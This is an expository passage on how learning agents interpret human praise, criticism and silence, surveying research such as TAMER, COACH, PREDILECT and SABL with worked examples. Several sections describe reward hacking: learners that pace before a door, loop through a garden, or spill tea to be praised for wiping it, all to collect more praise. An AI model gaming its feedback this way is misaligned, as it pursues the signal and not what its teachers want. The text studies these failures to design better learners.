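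Since the clues are uncertain, the learner does better to average over the readings than to pick one. Suppose the timing and wording make it 60 per cent likely that she meant the turn, 20 per cent the whole trip, and 10 per cent each for putting the cup down and the walk back. Averaging the rows of the table using those probabilities gives −8.4 for the vase, −9.3 for the rug, −6.5 for the spill and −1.9 for delivery. The learner would then choose the left-hand route and have only a slight bias against delivering tea, which the next "thank you" can reverse.

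### Remarks about what comes next

In the virtual kitchen described earlier, most people rewarded the learner for objects it had never touched. Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, concluded that people use the reward signal to guide future actions as well as judge past ones. They changed their simulated robot so that people could guide it, and in a second user study its learning improved significantly on several measures.

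*Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2012) gives the examples of a child walking towards a dangerous street and a dog inching towards a steak. Most people would object sharply, although neither has done anything wrong yet. A learner that recognises such an objection as being about its plans can learn to avoid an accident before one happens.

Their version of TAMER runs on a humanoid robot named Nexi, which announces its next action aloud while still carrying out the current one. The trainer has four buttons instead of two, one pair for what the robot is doing and the other for what it has announced. Each pair has its own record of recent events and its own credit calculation, but both use the same delay rule. A press on the second pair produces a training example containing the state the robot expects to be in and the action it plans to take there.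 Both kinds of example go into one model of the trainer's approval. If the tea robot said "left, past the vase" and the teacher pressed the minus button for plans, the model's predicted approval for walking past the vase would fall, even if the robot then went another way.

The paper describes a prototype and doesn't compare training with and without the extra buttons. If people used speech instead of buttons, the robot would also have to work out which kind of feedback it was getting. Knox and colleagues suggest using pitch and volume for this, but they had not tried it.

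A robot that announces its plans can also consider whether a remark is about what it is about to do. If she says "no!" just as it turns towards the vase, and she has never objected to the things it did in the previous few seconds, she is more likely objecting to the plan. The robot can easily check by stopping. If she says "that's better", she probably meant the plan, but if she goes on to complain about the tea on the rug, she was objecting to something else.

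### Why "great" cannot separate features

Even when we know which moment a remark refers to, we may not know which features of that moment it is about. In the first worked example from the shape-collecting game, "Keep it up excellent" (a score of 17) praised collecting two pink squares and one blue circle, which led to estimated values of 19.7 for pink squares and 9.8 for blue circles.

The remark measured only a weighted average, two-thirds pink square and one-third blue circle. Weights of 17 and 17 fit it, as do 20 and 11 or 28 and −5. The learner settled near 20 and 10 because that pair is the closest to zero of all the pairs that fit.

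More praise for the same haul barely helps. If the learner collected the same three objects a thousand times and got the same praise each time, the standard deviation for pink squares would fall only from 2.4 to 2.2, and that for blue circles would stay at about 4.5, because every remark measures the same average. The learner can separate two features using bare praise only if they sometimes occur apart or in different proportions.

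Suppose the learner next collects one pink square and two yellow triangles, and the teacher writes "Not a good move", which scores −10. The learner first predicts the score from its current beliefs. Pink squares stand at 19.7 and yellow triangles at 0, so it expects 19.7/3, or 6.6. The actual score is 16.6 lower, and the learner has to distribute that error among the weights:

change in weight j = error × c_j / v

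Here c_j is the covariance, under the learner's beliefs, between weight j and the average worth of this haul. It is large if the feature makes up much of the haul and the learner knows little about it. The predicted score has variance v = 12.2.

| Feature | Share of the haul | Variance before | c_j | Change | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pink square | 1/3 | 5.7 | 1.9 | −2.6 | 17.1 |
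| yellow triangle | 2/3 | 25 | 16.7 | −22.5 | −22.5 |
| blue circle | 0 | 20.2 | −3.2 | +4.4 | 14.2 |

The learner assigns nearly all the blame to yellow triangles because they made up two-thirds of the haul and it had no evidence about them. The earlier praise had already made the learner fairly confident that pink squares were good, so they get only about a ninth as much blame as yellow triangles. They would have got half as much if the learner had been equally unsure of both.

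The estimated value of blue circles rises even though this haul contained none, because the first remark left a negative correlation between the estimates for blue circles and pink squares. If pink squares are worth a little less than the learner thought, blue circles must have earned more of the praise. This inference is sound, but it can still be wrong. If blue circles are really worth −5, the complaint about yellow triangles has moved the learner further from the truth.

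A third haul can correct this. Because the learner now rates blue circles at 14.2, it will readily collect them from a corner that has no pink squares. If it takes only blue circles and gets another "Not a good move", their weight falls to −9.4. The weight of pink squares rises to 28.3, since the first praise must have been for them alone, and that of yellow triangles falls further, to −27.9. The weights are far too large in magnitude, but their order is right.

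Misplaced praise tends to correct itself like this, because the learner seeks out what it overrates and the teacher gets another chance to complain. Misplaced blame tends to last, because a robot that has wrongly blamed the rug will keep off it, and the teacher never gets a chance to say the rug is fine. The designer can reduce the problem by having the robot try, when little is at stake, a route that shares only one feature with the run the teacher criticised, such as one that crosses the rug far from the vase and without any tea.

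### Praise that names a feature

The teacher can settle what her remark refers to by saying what she liked. If her first remark had been "Excellent pink squares", with the same score of 17 and pink squares as its only target, their weight would have risen to 16.7 with a standard deviation of 0.7, and blue circles would have stayed at 0. After the same "Not a good move", yellow triangles would be at −22.2 and pink squares at 16.4. Blue circles would still be at 0, without the spurious rise, because nobody had said anything about them.

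The software has to keep praise together with the name of the thing praised. Because of the comma in "Excellent, those pink squares", the literal learner of Sumers and colleagues would apply the praise to everything collected and then treat "those pink squares" as a neutral remark.

Named praise can identify a result without identifying the action that produced it. When a person says "Great, you didn't spill any!" to a learner carrying tea, the learner can infer that she doesn't want tea spilled, but it still has to find out which of its actions prevented the spill. It may have been walking more slowly or taking a wider turn. Finding this out is easier than guessing what she wanted, because the learner can test it without her by walking at different speeds and watching the tea.

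### Reading the remark against the scene

People often don't name the feature they mean because it's obvious to anyone watching. A language model given a description of the scene can often fill it in, as QuickLAP does when a driver corrects the car. Abi Nader and colleagues built driving scenes in which features were hard to separate. For example, the driver had to steer through a puddle to get away from a traffic cone, and she disliked both, but the puddle less.

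Their comparisons, run with simulated drivers, show how much the learner gains from knowing which feature matters. In the scene with the cone and the puddle, learning from steering alone left an error of 0.59 between the learned weights and the true ones. When a language model picked out the relevant features and the learner changed mainly those, the error fell to 0.30. When the model also estimated how far and in which direction each weight should move, the error fell to 0.08, though the spread around that last figure was larger than the figure itself.

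In a simulated robot-arm task, picking out the features a remark referred to made almost no difference to the error (0.100 against 0.102), whereas it solved about half the problem in the other setting. Estimating size and direction brought the robot-arm error down to about 0.04. Hiding the physical correction and its effects from the language model made the results worse, as one would expect for remarks like "Be careful."

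Real drivers were harder to interpret than simulated ones. In a study with 15 non-experts, drivers often said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any feature on the learner's list. The combined system learned significantly better than a version that left the steering out of the update, probably because it could learn from the steering when the words matched no feature, which isn't possible when a teacher only comments.

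The length of the feature list also matters, because each extra feature is one more thing a vague remark could be about. Over five successive corrections to a simulated robot arm, FLEX, the feature-editing system in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, kept performing well, while a method that could only add features got worse as irrelevant ones piled up. FLEX also benefited from splitting the work into separate questions for the language model. In the small simulated rooms, it never scored below 0.91, while a language model that rewrote the whole list at once scored between 0.64 and 0.99, depending on what was wrong with the list.

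FLEX relies on common sense to decide what is relevant, and the researchers acknowledge that this fails for personal or unusual preferences. In their coffee-carrying task, the right answer was to ignore a wooden bowl on the table. If the bowl had belonged to the teacher's grandmother, a system that removed bowls from its list of relevant features could not have learned from the teacher's complaints about it. The 12-person study could not reveal this problem because the researchers assigned each participant a preference to teach, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. A designer can lower the risk by reducing the variance of features that seem irrelevant instead of deleting them, as QuickLAP does, so that repeated remarks can still change their weights.

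### Highlights inside a preferred clip

The methods so far take the moment as given and look for the feature. *PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) instead uses the feature to find the moment. Teachers watch two clips of a robot, choose the one they prefer, and can then type a reason. A preference on its own is similar to "great" because it identifies the better clip but gives no reason.

The system handles the reason as follows:

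1. GPT-4 receives the text, a short description of the task and a list of features (in the main experiment, distance to the goal, distance to people, and speed). For each feature the text mentions, it returns whether the teacher was pleased or displeased and whether the value was high or low.
2. The program calculates each feature at every step of the preferred clip.
3. It looks for the stretch of a fixed length where the feature was highest or lowest, and marks it as a good or bad highlight.
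4. It trains a reward model to predict the teacher's choices and also to give higher rewards to good highlights and lower rewards to bad ones.

If a teacher prefers a clip because the robot "did not hit a human", most of the credit goes to the seconds when the robot was furthest from people, instead of being spread evenly over the clip.

In two simulated tasks, a program acted as the teacher and gave the wrong preference 10 per cent of the time. A learner given highlights as well as preferences improved faster with 200 comparisons than a standard method did with 400. Highlights could not replace preferences, though. In one task, the learner earned a reward of 2,378 using both, but highlights alone earned it only 635 with 200 comparisons and 968 with 400.

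The researchers then collected 400 preferences from each of two groups of 20 people, who watched a simulated robot make its way between three pedestrians. Only one group could give reasons for its preferences. The robot reached a reward of just over 0.8 with a reward model trained on that group's feedback, compared with about 0.6 for the other group. The text box for reasons was optional, but people used it 61 per cent of the time when they had a preference.

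GPT-4 identified the right feature for 86 per cent of the descriptions, the right sentiment for 77 per cent and the right magnitude for 80 per cent, judged against a single human labeller. The person had not mentioned about 12 per cent of the features it reported. These percentages all look like fractions of a few dozen cases, so they are rough. Most of the errors agreed with the prompt's description of the robot's goal, which suggests that the model was filling in what a sensible person would want. A language model makes the same mistake when it scores a spill as bad after the teacher has just said "oh well".

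A second weakness is that the program looks for highlights only in the preferred clip. In one of the researchers' examples, a person liked a clip partly because the robot "moved at a slower pace", and GPT-4 labelled speed as negative and high. The program would mark the fastest stretch of the preferred clip as bad. A label of positive and low, which GPT-4 gave for a very similar sentence, would mark the slowest stretch as good. Both labels teach the learner to slow down, but the first does it by criticising part of a clip the person liked. A reason about the other clip, such as "the other one nearly hit someone", would cause the same problem. The program could avoid it by asking the language model which clip each reason refers to.

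### Asking which feature she meant

A system can avoid most of this interpretation by asking a question with a fixed list of answers. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018), people see a simulated car drive through the same scene in two ways and say which they prefer. They then choose which of seven features, including speed and distance to other cars, was most responsible for their preference.

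To learn from the answer, the system needs a model of how people choose which feature to name. Basu and colleagues assume that each feature contributes the difference in its count between the two runs multiplied by its weight, and that the probability of naming it rises exponentially with that contribution. On the tea robot's two routes, the counts for the vase and the rug both differ by 2, the spill by 1 and the delivery by 0, so with the teacher's weights of −4, 0, −6 and +10 the contributions are 8, 0, 6 and 0. If we halve these before taking exponentials, she would answer "the vase" 71 per cent of the time, "the spill" 26 per cent, and "the rug" or "the delivery" about 1 per cent each. A teacher who minded only the rug, with a weight of −4, would say "the vase" less than 2 per cent of the time. The answer "the vase" is therefore about 40 times as likely from the first teacher as from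 the second.

People can also answer "I don't know", in which case the system learns only from the preference. It predicts this answer when all the features contribute about equally, and avoids asking about such pairs of runs.

In simulations with 20 different sets of true weights and up to 40 questions, the system learned the weights significantly faster with the feature question than without it, and it still learned better when the simulated people made mistakes. In a pilot with a few real users, the question also seemed to make the preferences more accurate. The estimates imply that for two runs whose rewards differ by 0.5, people would choose the better one 94 per cent of the time when the system also asked about features, and 69 per cent when it didn't. This may be partly because the system, to get useful answers about features, picked pairs of runs that differed in only a few of them,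 and such pairs are easier to compare. In a later laboratory study, people preferred the driving style the car learned this way and found the car easier to train.

The same approach works after a remark. If the teacher says "not a good move", the robot can ask "the vase, the tea or something else?" The option "something else" matters because her reason may not be on the list. If she had to choose a listed item, the robot would wrongly treat her answer as a complaint about that item.

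Each question interrupts her, so the robot has to choose which ones to ask. Basu and colleagues' system picks the question it expects to rule out the most candidate weights, whether or not the answer would change how the car drives. A household robot would do better to ask only if the answer would change what it does next. After the spilled tea, it should ask whether she meant the turn or the whole trip, because under one reading it would go round to the left and under the other it would go straight past the vase again. It doesn't need to ask whether she minded the vase or the spill, because the left-hand route avoids both.

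## Whether praise is a reward to maximise or a sign that an action was right

Suppose the learner has scored "good" at +1 and worked out that the teacher meant its last step towards the door. It still has to decide whether the +1 is a reward to maximise or a sign that the step was right. It should collect as many rewards as it can, but it needs a sign only until it knows the way. The difference hardly matters for a single decision. Over a series of decisions, a robot that maximises praise can end up pacing in front of the door to get more of it, instead of going through.

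### Four things a score can measure

Here, h is the score of a remark about action a in state s. A reward n steps away counts γⁿ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1.

If h is an immediate reward, the learner adds up the scores it expects over time and looks for the actions with the highest total:

Q(s,a) = h + γ · (the highest total available from the next state)

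Standard reinforcement learning treats every reward as something to maximise. The regression on sentiment scores also treats a score as a reward, one that measures the worth of the objects the remark is about.

If h is a long-run value, the score is Q*(s,a), the total reward the teacher expects if the learner takes action a now and acts optimally afterwards. The learner then doesn't need to add up future rewards and only has to take the action with the highest score, as TAMER does.

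If h is an advantage, the teacher compares the action with what the learner usually does:

h = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s)

Here π is the learner's current policy. Q^π(s,a) is the expected total reward if the learner takes action a in state s and then follows π, and V^π(s) is the expected total reward if it follows π from state s onward.

If h is evidence about which action is correct, it isn't an amount of reward at all. The learner asks how likely the teacher would be to give this score if the action were right and how likely if it were wrong. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each policy π* that she might be trying to teach:

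P(π* | h₁ … hₙ) ∝ P(π*) · P(h₁ | s₁,a₁,π*) · … · P(hₙ | sₙ,aₙ,π*)

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, built a learner that treats praise as a sign that an action was right. Each piece of feedback has a score h from −1 to 1, which multiplies the odds that the action is right by e^(2h). If four actions are equally likely to be right, one score of +1 raises the probability for the praised action from 25 to 71 per cent, a second raises it to 95, and the tenth barely changes it.

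The tea robot's choice between its two routes shows how the scores would differ. The straight route is worth −4 to the teacher and the left-hand route +10. Suppose the robot takes the left-hand route 20 per cent of the time as a novice and 90 per cent after some training. Its usual behaviour is worth −1.2 on average at first and 8.6 later.

| What the score measures | Left-hand route, novice | Left-hand route, trained | Straight route, novice | Straight route, trained |
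|---|---|---|---|---|
| reward or long-run value | +10 | +10 | −4 | −4 |
| advantage | +11.2 | +1.4 | −2.8 | −12.6 |
| which route is correct | right | right | wrong | wrong |

Reward and long-run value coincide here because nothing follows the choice of route. A teacher who reports advantages praises the left-hand route warmly while it is new and barely mentions it once it is routine. By then, a return to the straight route annoys her much more than taking it did at the beginning.

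### Pacing in front of the door

Suppose the robot is one step from a door that the teacher wants it to go through. She gives +1 for each step towards the door, including the step through it, and 0 for each step away. Going through the door ends the lesson. The robot treats her scores as rewards, with a discount factor of 0.9.

Going through earns 1. If the robot instead steps back, steps forward, and keeps doing so, it earns

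0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0 + 0.9³ × 1 + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.81) = 4.7

The robot therefore paces. The learning algorithm has worked correctly, because pacing does collect the most praise. Ho and colleagues call a loop that returns the learner to where it started with a net gain in reward a positive reward cycle. Here, the loop earns more reward than doing what the teacher wanted.

The teacher could break the cycle by giving more than 4.7 for going through the door, or by giving less than −0.71 for each step back. The designer could also lower the discount factor. Below about 0.62, the praise for later steps counts for too little to make pacing worthwhile. Reading the scores as long-run values or as evidence stops the pacing without any help from the teacher, since a step forward scores higher than a step back and the agent doesn't add the scores up.

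A learner that treats praise as reward to maximise can get more of it by going in circles than by reaching its goal, even if the teacher criticises every wrong move. In the task that Ho and colleagues gave their participants, a dog starts on the bottom-left tile of a three-by-three grid and must reach its house at the top right without entering the garden, which covers the four tiles at the bottom right. The right route is up, up, right, right. If the teacher gives +1 for every right move and −1 for every wrong one, this route is worth 3.4 at a discount factor of 0.9. But the dog can also go up, up and right, then down through the garden and back to the start. Leaving the garden counts as a right move, so this loop has four rewarded moves and two punished ones, and repeating it for ever is worth 4.1. A smaller loop that crosses only one garden tile is worth 5.8.

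### How people reward a dog on a path

The task can therefore distinguish teachers who think of rewards as incentives from teachers who use them to say "right" and "wrong". Only the first group has a reason to avoid creating these loops, or to remove them once the dog exploits them.

In the first experiment, 39 people on Mechanical Turk each judged 24 single moves, one for every possible step on the grid, each by a different dog. They answered with a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through a scolding (−0.5), nothing (0) and praise (+0.5) to a few treats (+1). The researchers didn't want to assume that a scolding exactly cancels praise, so they also asked each person which sequences of these responses a dog would like. For example, 35 of the 39 thought a dog would prefer two scoldings and four praises to nothing.

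The answers of 36 of the 39 people created at least one positive reward cycle. The six-step loop through the garden earned an average of +1.20 (95 per cent interval 0.83 to 1.61). The researchers calculated that a reward-maximising learner with a discount factor of 0.99 would go round in circles if given the feedback from any of 38 of the 39 people.

The feedback fell into two main patterns. Fifteen people rewarded right moves and punished wrong ones. Sixteen rewarded any step onto a path tile, even a step away from the house. Eleven of those sixteen had mentioned the house when describing the goal beforehand, so most had understood the task. They may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it to go home, or assuming that it could tell path from garden.

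This second pattern is a problem for a reward-maximising learner, which can collect treats by walking to and fro. It's also a problem for a learner that takes each reward as a sign that the move was correct, because it is rewarded for going both forwards and backwards. So the experiment is better evidence against the view that people use rewards as incentives than for any particular account of what they are signalling. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier paper on the same data, found one participant whose feedback looked designed for a reward-maximising learner.

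People might have used the two ends of the slider differently because praise and scolding are words, while treats and shocks are the classic tools of animal training. Ho and colleagues tested this with another 80 people, giving half a slider with only physical feedback (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and the other half one with only verbal feedback (harsh scolding, scolding, praise, strong praise). Positive reward cycles appeared in the answers of 36 of the 40 people with the physical slider and 35 of the 40 with the verbal one.

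### Praise fades, but not to zero

People have no chance to adjust when they see only single moves by different dogs, so in the second set of experiments each person taught one dog over several "days". The dog's moves were fixed in advance and improved whatever the person did, but all the participants in the first of these experiments thought the dog was responding to them at least a little.

In that experiment, 37 people watched the dog improve, do the task perfectly for two days, and then walk the six-step loop. The loop still earned an average of +0.67. Feedback for the three right moves before the final one fell slightly from day to day but was still about 0.65 at the end. In the other experiment, 41 people saw seven perfect days before the loop. The loop then earned only 0.19, which was not significantly more than zero, and the right moves earned 0.43.

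A teacher using praise as an incentive would have to reduce it in this way to remove the loop, but could have removed the loop much faster by sharply cutting the rewards on the path or punishing the garden more. A simpler explanation is that people find a move less worthy of praise once the learner has mastered it, as the advantage reading predicts.

MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested that idea more directly. People watched a virtual dog whose final attempt was much the same in every condition but followed worse, similar or better ones. Feedback on the final attempt tended to be positive when the dog was improving and negative when it was getting worse. TAMER's model assigns one expected score to each action in each state, so it can't represent this effect of earlier attempts. A learner that uses it will treat the difference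 as noise or as a change of mind by the trainer.

The researchers built a learning algorithm around this finding, called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). It uses the teacher's score directly as the advantage and adjusts the parameters θ of the learner's policy:

change in θ = α · h · ∇ log π(a|s)

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to move the parameters to make action a more likely, and α is a step size. Praise makes the action more likely and criticism makes it less likely. In a simple version with one parameter per action, the change is proportional to 1 − π(a|s), so praise changes the parameter eight times as much for an action the learner takes 20 per cent of the time as for one it takes 90 per cent of the time. A teacher who forgets to stop praising a habit therefore does little harm. MacGlashan and colleagues proved that the algorithm converges to a local optimum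 if the scores are advantages, and used it to teach several behaviours to a physical robot.

The dog experiments support this only in part. To judge an advantage, a teacher has to know how well the learner usually does. People's daily ratings of the dog's ability had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability, though their ratings of its improvement were much less accurate (0.44). But a move that the learner always makes has an advantage of zero, and people were still giving 0.43 for such moves after seven perfect days. Their praise seems to reflect both whether a move is better than before and whether it is still right.

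If a teacher's praise depends on how well the learner usually does, regression on sentiment scores can misjudge the rewards. Suppose a novice in the shape-collecting game, which usually picks up objects with negative values, collects blue circles worth 3 points, and the teacher writes "great" (about 19 on the sentiment scale). Weeks later, when it always collects pink squares worth 9 points, she writes "okay" (6.8). A learner that treats the scores as rewards will conclude that blue circles are better than pink squares. It could avoid this by recording what it usually earned at the time of each remark and adding that to the score.

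### Whether teachers adapt to a learner that exploits them

The dog in the second set of experiments didn't learn from participants' feedback, so they never saw it exploit them. In the third set, the learners did. This set had three experiments with 180 participants each, and each participant taught one of six learners for ten days of up to ten moves each. Two of the learners treated feedback as evidence about the correct policy. The other four maximised reward, either by trial and error or by planning ahead with a map of the grid, and started with either neutral or optimistic expectations about moves they hadn't tried. Participants gave feedback with five buttons instead of the slider. In one experiment the dog made a random move 20 per cent of the time, and in another it never did. In the last, the learner was a four-year-old called Alex who had to reach the bathroom without walking on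 a white carpet.

People taught all six learners to stay on the path, but only the learners that treated feedback as evidence that an action was right reliably finished the task. The reward-maximising learners walked about on the path collecting praise. Learners that planned ahead, and so were better at maximising reward, were harder to train than those that learned by trial and error.

Ho and colleagues also ran simulated teachers, which taught all six learners the task by giving a large reward for entering the house and moderate punishments for going into the garden or walking backwards. The human teachers did not find this strategy. They rewarded the right moves along the path as much when the dog was exploiting them as when it wasn't. In the experiment with random moves, the difference between the two groups was 0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1, and dogs that planned ahead got about 0.05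 more than dogs that learned by trial and error.

However, this analysis covers only the rewards for right moves. A teacher can also break a cycle by punishing more, and other experiments provide some evidence that people do. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014), people taught a simulated robot to find its way through a grid of 30 tiles, using one key for reward and another for punishment. Each person taught a learner with one of five discount factors. Every teacher gave more reward than punishment when the discount factor was 0, but most gave more punishment when it was 0.99 or 1.

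Knox and Stone think people were partly adapting to the learner. One participant, whose learner had a discount factor of 0.9, reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. The groups were small (seven to ten people), and a robot that wanders gives its teacher more to punish. But the learners that did reach the goal at high discount factors had received the most punishment, which suggests that some teachers, though not most, had found a method that worked.

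### Discounting human reward

Knox and Stone, who approached the problem as designers, had noticed that systems that learn from human reward nearly always discount the future heavily, but nobody had explained why this worked. The discount factor is rarely below 0.9 when a programmer writes the reward function, but earlier systems trained by people had used 0.7 or 0.75, and TAMER in effect uses 0.

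Knox and Stone's explanation is that people tend to give more reward than punishment. In Thomaz and Breazeal's virtual kitchen, about 70 per cent of the reward signals were positive. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER learners on Tetris or Mountain Car, 45 gave more reward than punishment, including eight whose Tetris players could hardly clear a line. When people give this much positive reward, there is nearly always a loop of behaviour that earns a net positive reward, which they call a positive circuit.

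They first tested this on recordings of 19 people who had trained a Mountain Car learner. They built a model of reward from each person's feedback and used it to train a new learner for 4,000 attempts. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 new learners ended up with the worst possible performance, and with 0.99, 18 did. As their driving got worse, they collected more predicted praise.

The people in these recordings had been training a learner that ignored the future, so their feedback may not have suited one that considered future rewards. The grid experiment avoided this problem because people trained each learner with the discount factor being tested. The result was similar, with fewer learners reaching the goal five times in the 300 steps allowed as the discount factor rose. Of the 42 reward models that people created, 35 contained at least one positive circuit.

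A teacher can avoid the problem by giving only punishment, since a learner that loses points with every step will try to end the task quickly. But this works only if every way of ending the task is good. If a pit also ends the task and is closer than the goal, the learner will jump into it.

### The case for reinforcement

Knox and Stone also found conditions in which treating praise as reward works very well. They reran the grid experiment with one change. When the robot reached the goal, it went straight back to the start, and its learning algorithm kept adding up rewards as if the task had not ended.

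This helps in the door example because reaching the goal no longer ends the praise. If going through the door puts the robot back at the start, every step towards the door earns +1, and so does going through it. The robot can then collect +1 on every step forever, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while pacing is still worth only 4.7.

With this change, learners with discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 did about equally well, though 0.99 had the highest proportion of complete successes. The far-sighted learners also coped better with unfamiliar situations. Knox and Stone started the successful learners from each of ten tiles off the usual route, and 18 of the 19 with a discount factor of 0.99 found the goal from all ten. When the researchers blocked the usual route, 9 of those 19 found another way round, compared with one of the 14 with a discount factor of 0.9 and none with a lower one.

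So a learner that treats praise as reward can find out where its teacher wants it to go, as well as which steps she approves of. A learner that only copies approved steps is stuck when the route changes. In the household, a robot that learned this way would know how to get to the table but not that the tea belongs there. If people's praise only commented on individual steps, it's hard to see how a learner could work out the goal from it.

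The result depends on a learner that can recalculate the value of every tile about 40 times per step. A more realistic learner, which mostly updated tiles near the robot, took an average of 272 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 93 for the learner that updated every tile. It kept returning to places where it had already received praise. Knox and Stone therefore recommend ignoring future reward in current applications and leaving far-sighted learning to research.

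The reinforcement view has other support. Children and dogs do learn to maximise rewards, and Ho and colleagues cite studies in which praise and smiles activated some of the same brain areas as money and food. They also concede that praise can only work as a sign of correctness because it is pleasant. If the sign were arbitrary, a shock could just as well mean "right". Their learners also had no motivation other than the feedback. A real dog gets tired of pacing and wants to go indoors, so a sensible owner can reward every step without worrying about cycles. This could explain the first experiment, in which people could rely only on their ideas of dogs, but not why people kept rewarding the same steps in the third, when they could see that the dog wasn't going in.

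Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, argue that people treat praise as information about the value of an action, which remains true when nobody is there to praise it. If praise were simply a reward, the praised behaviour should fade once the praise stopped, just as an animal stops visiting a tree that no longer has honey. But a toddler whose mother encourages her to keep trying to open a box may go on trying after her mother has left the room, and a student whose mentor praised short, clear sentences may still write them years later.

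The argument is about people, who may also find they like clear sentences. It also gives a reason for a robot to store what a remark reveals about the task rather than the praise itself, since the owner who trained it will eventually stop commenting.

### When the choice makes no difference

The two views lead to the same choice when the task is a single decision, because there are no later rewards to add up. Each level of the shape-collecting game was a single decision, so we can't tell from the regression method's success there whether its scores measure reward or correctness. The views also lead to the same choice when the learner ignores future feedback, because it then picks the action with the highest immediate reward, which is the one the teacher marked as most correct.

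The two interpretations can agree even over a long series of decisions if the feedback has the right pattern. The simulated teachers who rewarded the dog heavily for entering the house and punished it for wrong moves succeeded with both kinds of learner. A designer who can instruct teachers could ask for this pattern, but the experiments suggest that most people will drift back to praising each good step, so it is safer to choose a learner that can handle such praise.

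### From buttons to words

Nearly all this evidence comes from keys, buttons and sliders. The closest to speech is a slider labelled only with scolding and praise, which produced almost as many positive reward cycles as the one labelled with taps and biscuits. Even there, people chose a label rather than their own words. It is reasonable to infer that spoken praise for individual steps will contain cycles too. How often they would occur in free conversation is unknown, and people make remarks much less often than they press keys, so many loops would go unpraised.

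Words do have one advantage, which is that they often show what the score measures:

| Remark | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| "that's better" | advantage: an improvement on what you usually do |
| "yes, that's the right way" | evidence that the action was correct |
| "keep going" | long-run value: this leads somewhere good |
| "I love having tea in the garden" | reward: an outcome she enjoys |
| "good" | any of these |

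A learner can use this to treat different remarks differently. It should plan ahead to bring about more tea in the garden, but not to hear "that's better" more often, because the easiest way to hear that would be to do badly first.

Remarks can produce the same kind of loop on a larger scale. Suppose the robot spills tea, the teacher says "not a good move" (−10), it wipes up the tea, and she says "excellent" (+17). If the robot treats both scores as rewards for what it did, each round of spilling and wiping earns −10 + 0.9 × 17 = 5.3, so it gains by spilling again. The regression on features would have this problem if "wipes up tea" were one of its features. If the robot instead treats the praise as evidence about the right action in that state, it concludes that it should wipe the rug when there is tea on it, and it still learns from the criticism not to spill any.

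## Reading silence, politeness and faint praise

What a remark or a silence reveals about an action depends on the teacher's habits. One teacher says "good" after every sensible step and nothing after mistakes, so silence suggests a mistake. Another speaks up only when something goes wrong, so silence suggests the action was fine. A third says "lovely" whatever happens, so the praise reveals nothing about the action.

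### A model of when teachers say nothing

TAMER ignores silence. Other learners record it as a reward of 0, which Loftin, Peng and colleagues consider ambiguous in *Learning Something from Nothing*. Zero is better than −1, so the learner might carry on as before, but it is worse than +1, so the learner might try something else.

In a longer paper, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, describe a teacher with three numbers. The error rate ε is the probability that she misjudges an action. The silence rates μ+ and μ− are the probabilities that she says nothing after an action she thinks is right and after one she thinks is wrong. Allowing for her errors, the probability of silence is

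(1 − ε)·μ+ + ε·μ− after a right action

ε·μ+ + (1 − ε)·μ− after a wrong action

A teacher with ε = 0.1, μ+ = 0.1 and μ− = 0.9 praises nearly everything she likes and seldom criticises. She is silent after 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 per cent of right actions and 82 per cent of wrong ones. If the learner thought an action was 50 per cent likely to be right, her silence lowers that to 18 per cent.

Loftin and colleagues name four strategies according to which actions usually get a response. With the same error rate and the same starting belief of 50 per cent, they give these results:

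| Strategy | μ+ | μ− | Chance the action was right, after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| balanced | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% |
| reward-focused | 0.1 | 0.9 | 18% |
| punishment-focused | 0.9 | 0.1 | 82% |
| inactive | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% |

Praise raises the chance to 90 per cent in every row because the silence rates cancel out of the calculation. A learner that is wrong about the teacher's strategy will therefore still interpret her praise and criticism correctly, but will misinterpret her silences.

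### How often people use each strategy

Loftin and colleagues studied which teaching strategies people use by having them train a cartoon dog to chase rats out of a field. A rat appeared every two seconds from one of twelve places, and the dog ran in one of four directions. The teacher could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. The researchers called a strategy reward-focused if the teacher responded to more than half of the right actions and fewer than half of the wrong ones, and used the same cutoffs to classify the others. In the first two studies, 125 training sessions were reward-focused, 93 balanced, 6 punishment-focused and 3 inactive.

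Those studies had recruited partly from dog-training forums, where rewarding good behaviour and ignoring the rest is standard advice. Of 519 sessions with Mechanical Turk workers, 86 per cent were balanced and 11 per cent reward-focused. Whether the learner looked like a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow made no significant difference. The only consistent result is that hardly anyone was punishment-focused, so a designer who treats silence as approval is assuming the rarest of the three useful strategies.

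Someone can also count as "balanced" while responding unevenly, for example to 95 per cent of the actions she thinks right but only 60 per cent of those she thinks wrong. At an error rate of 0.1, her silence lowers the chance that an action was right from 50 to 19 per cent.

Some people change strategy partway through a session. In the first study, 10 of the 64 sessions that began as reward-focused ended as balanced. One participant rewarded every correct move at first and then, as the dog improved, only some of them at random, so his silence meant "wrong" early on but much less later. The model assumes fixed silence rates, and Loftin and colleagues leave rates that change over time to future work. A simple remedy is to estimate the rates mainly from recent feedback.

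### SABL and I-SABL

Loftin and colleagues built two learners on this model. SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning) tracks the probability that each action is the right one in each situation. After every action, it multiplies each of these probabilities by how likely the teacher's response, including silence, would be if that action were right, then rescales them to add up to 1. It then takes the action with the highest probability. The designer must give SABL the teacher's silence rates.

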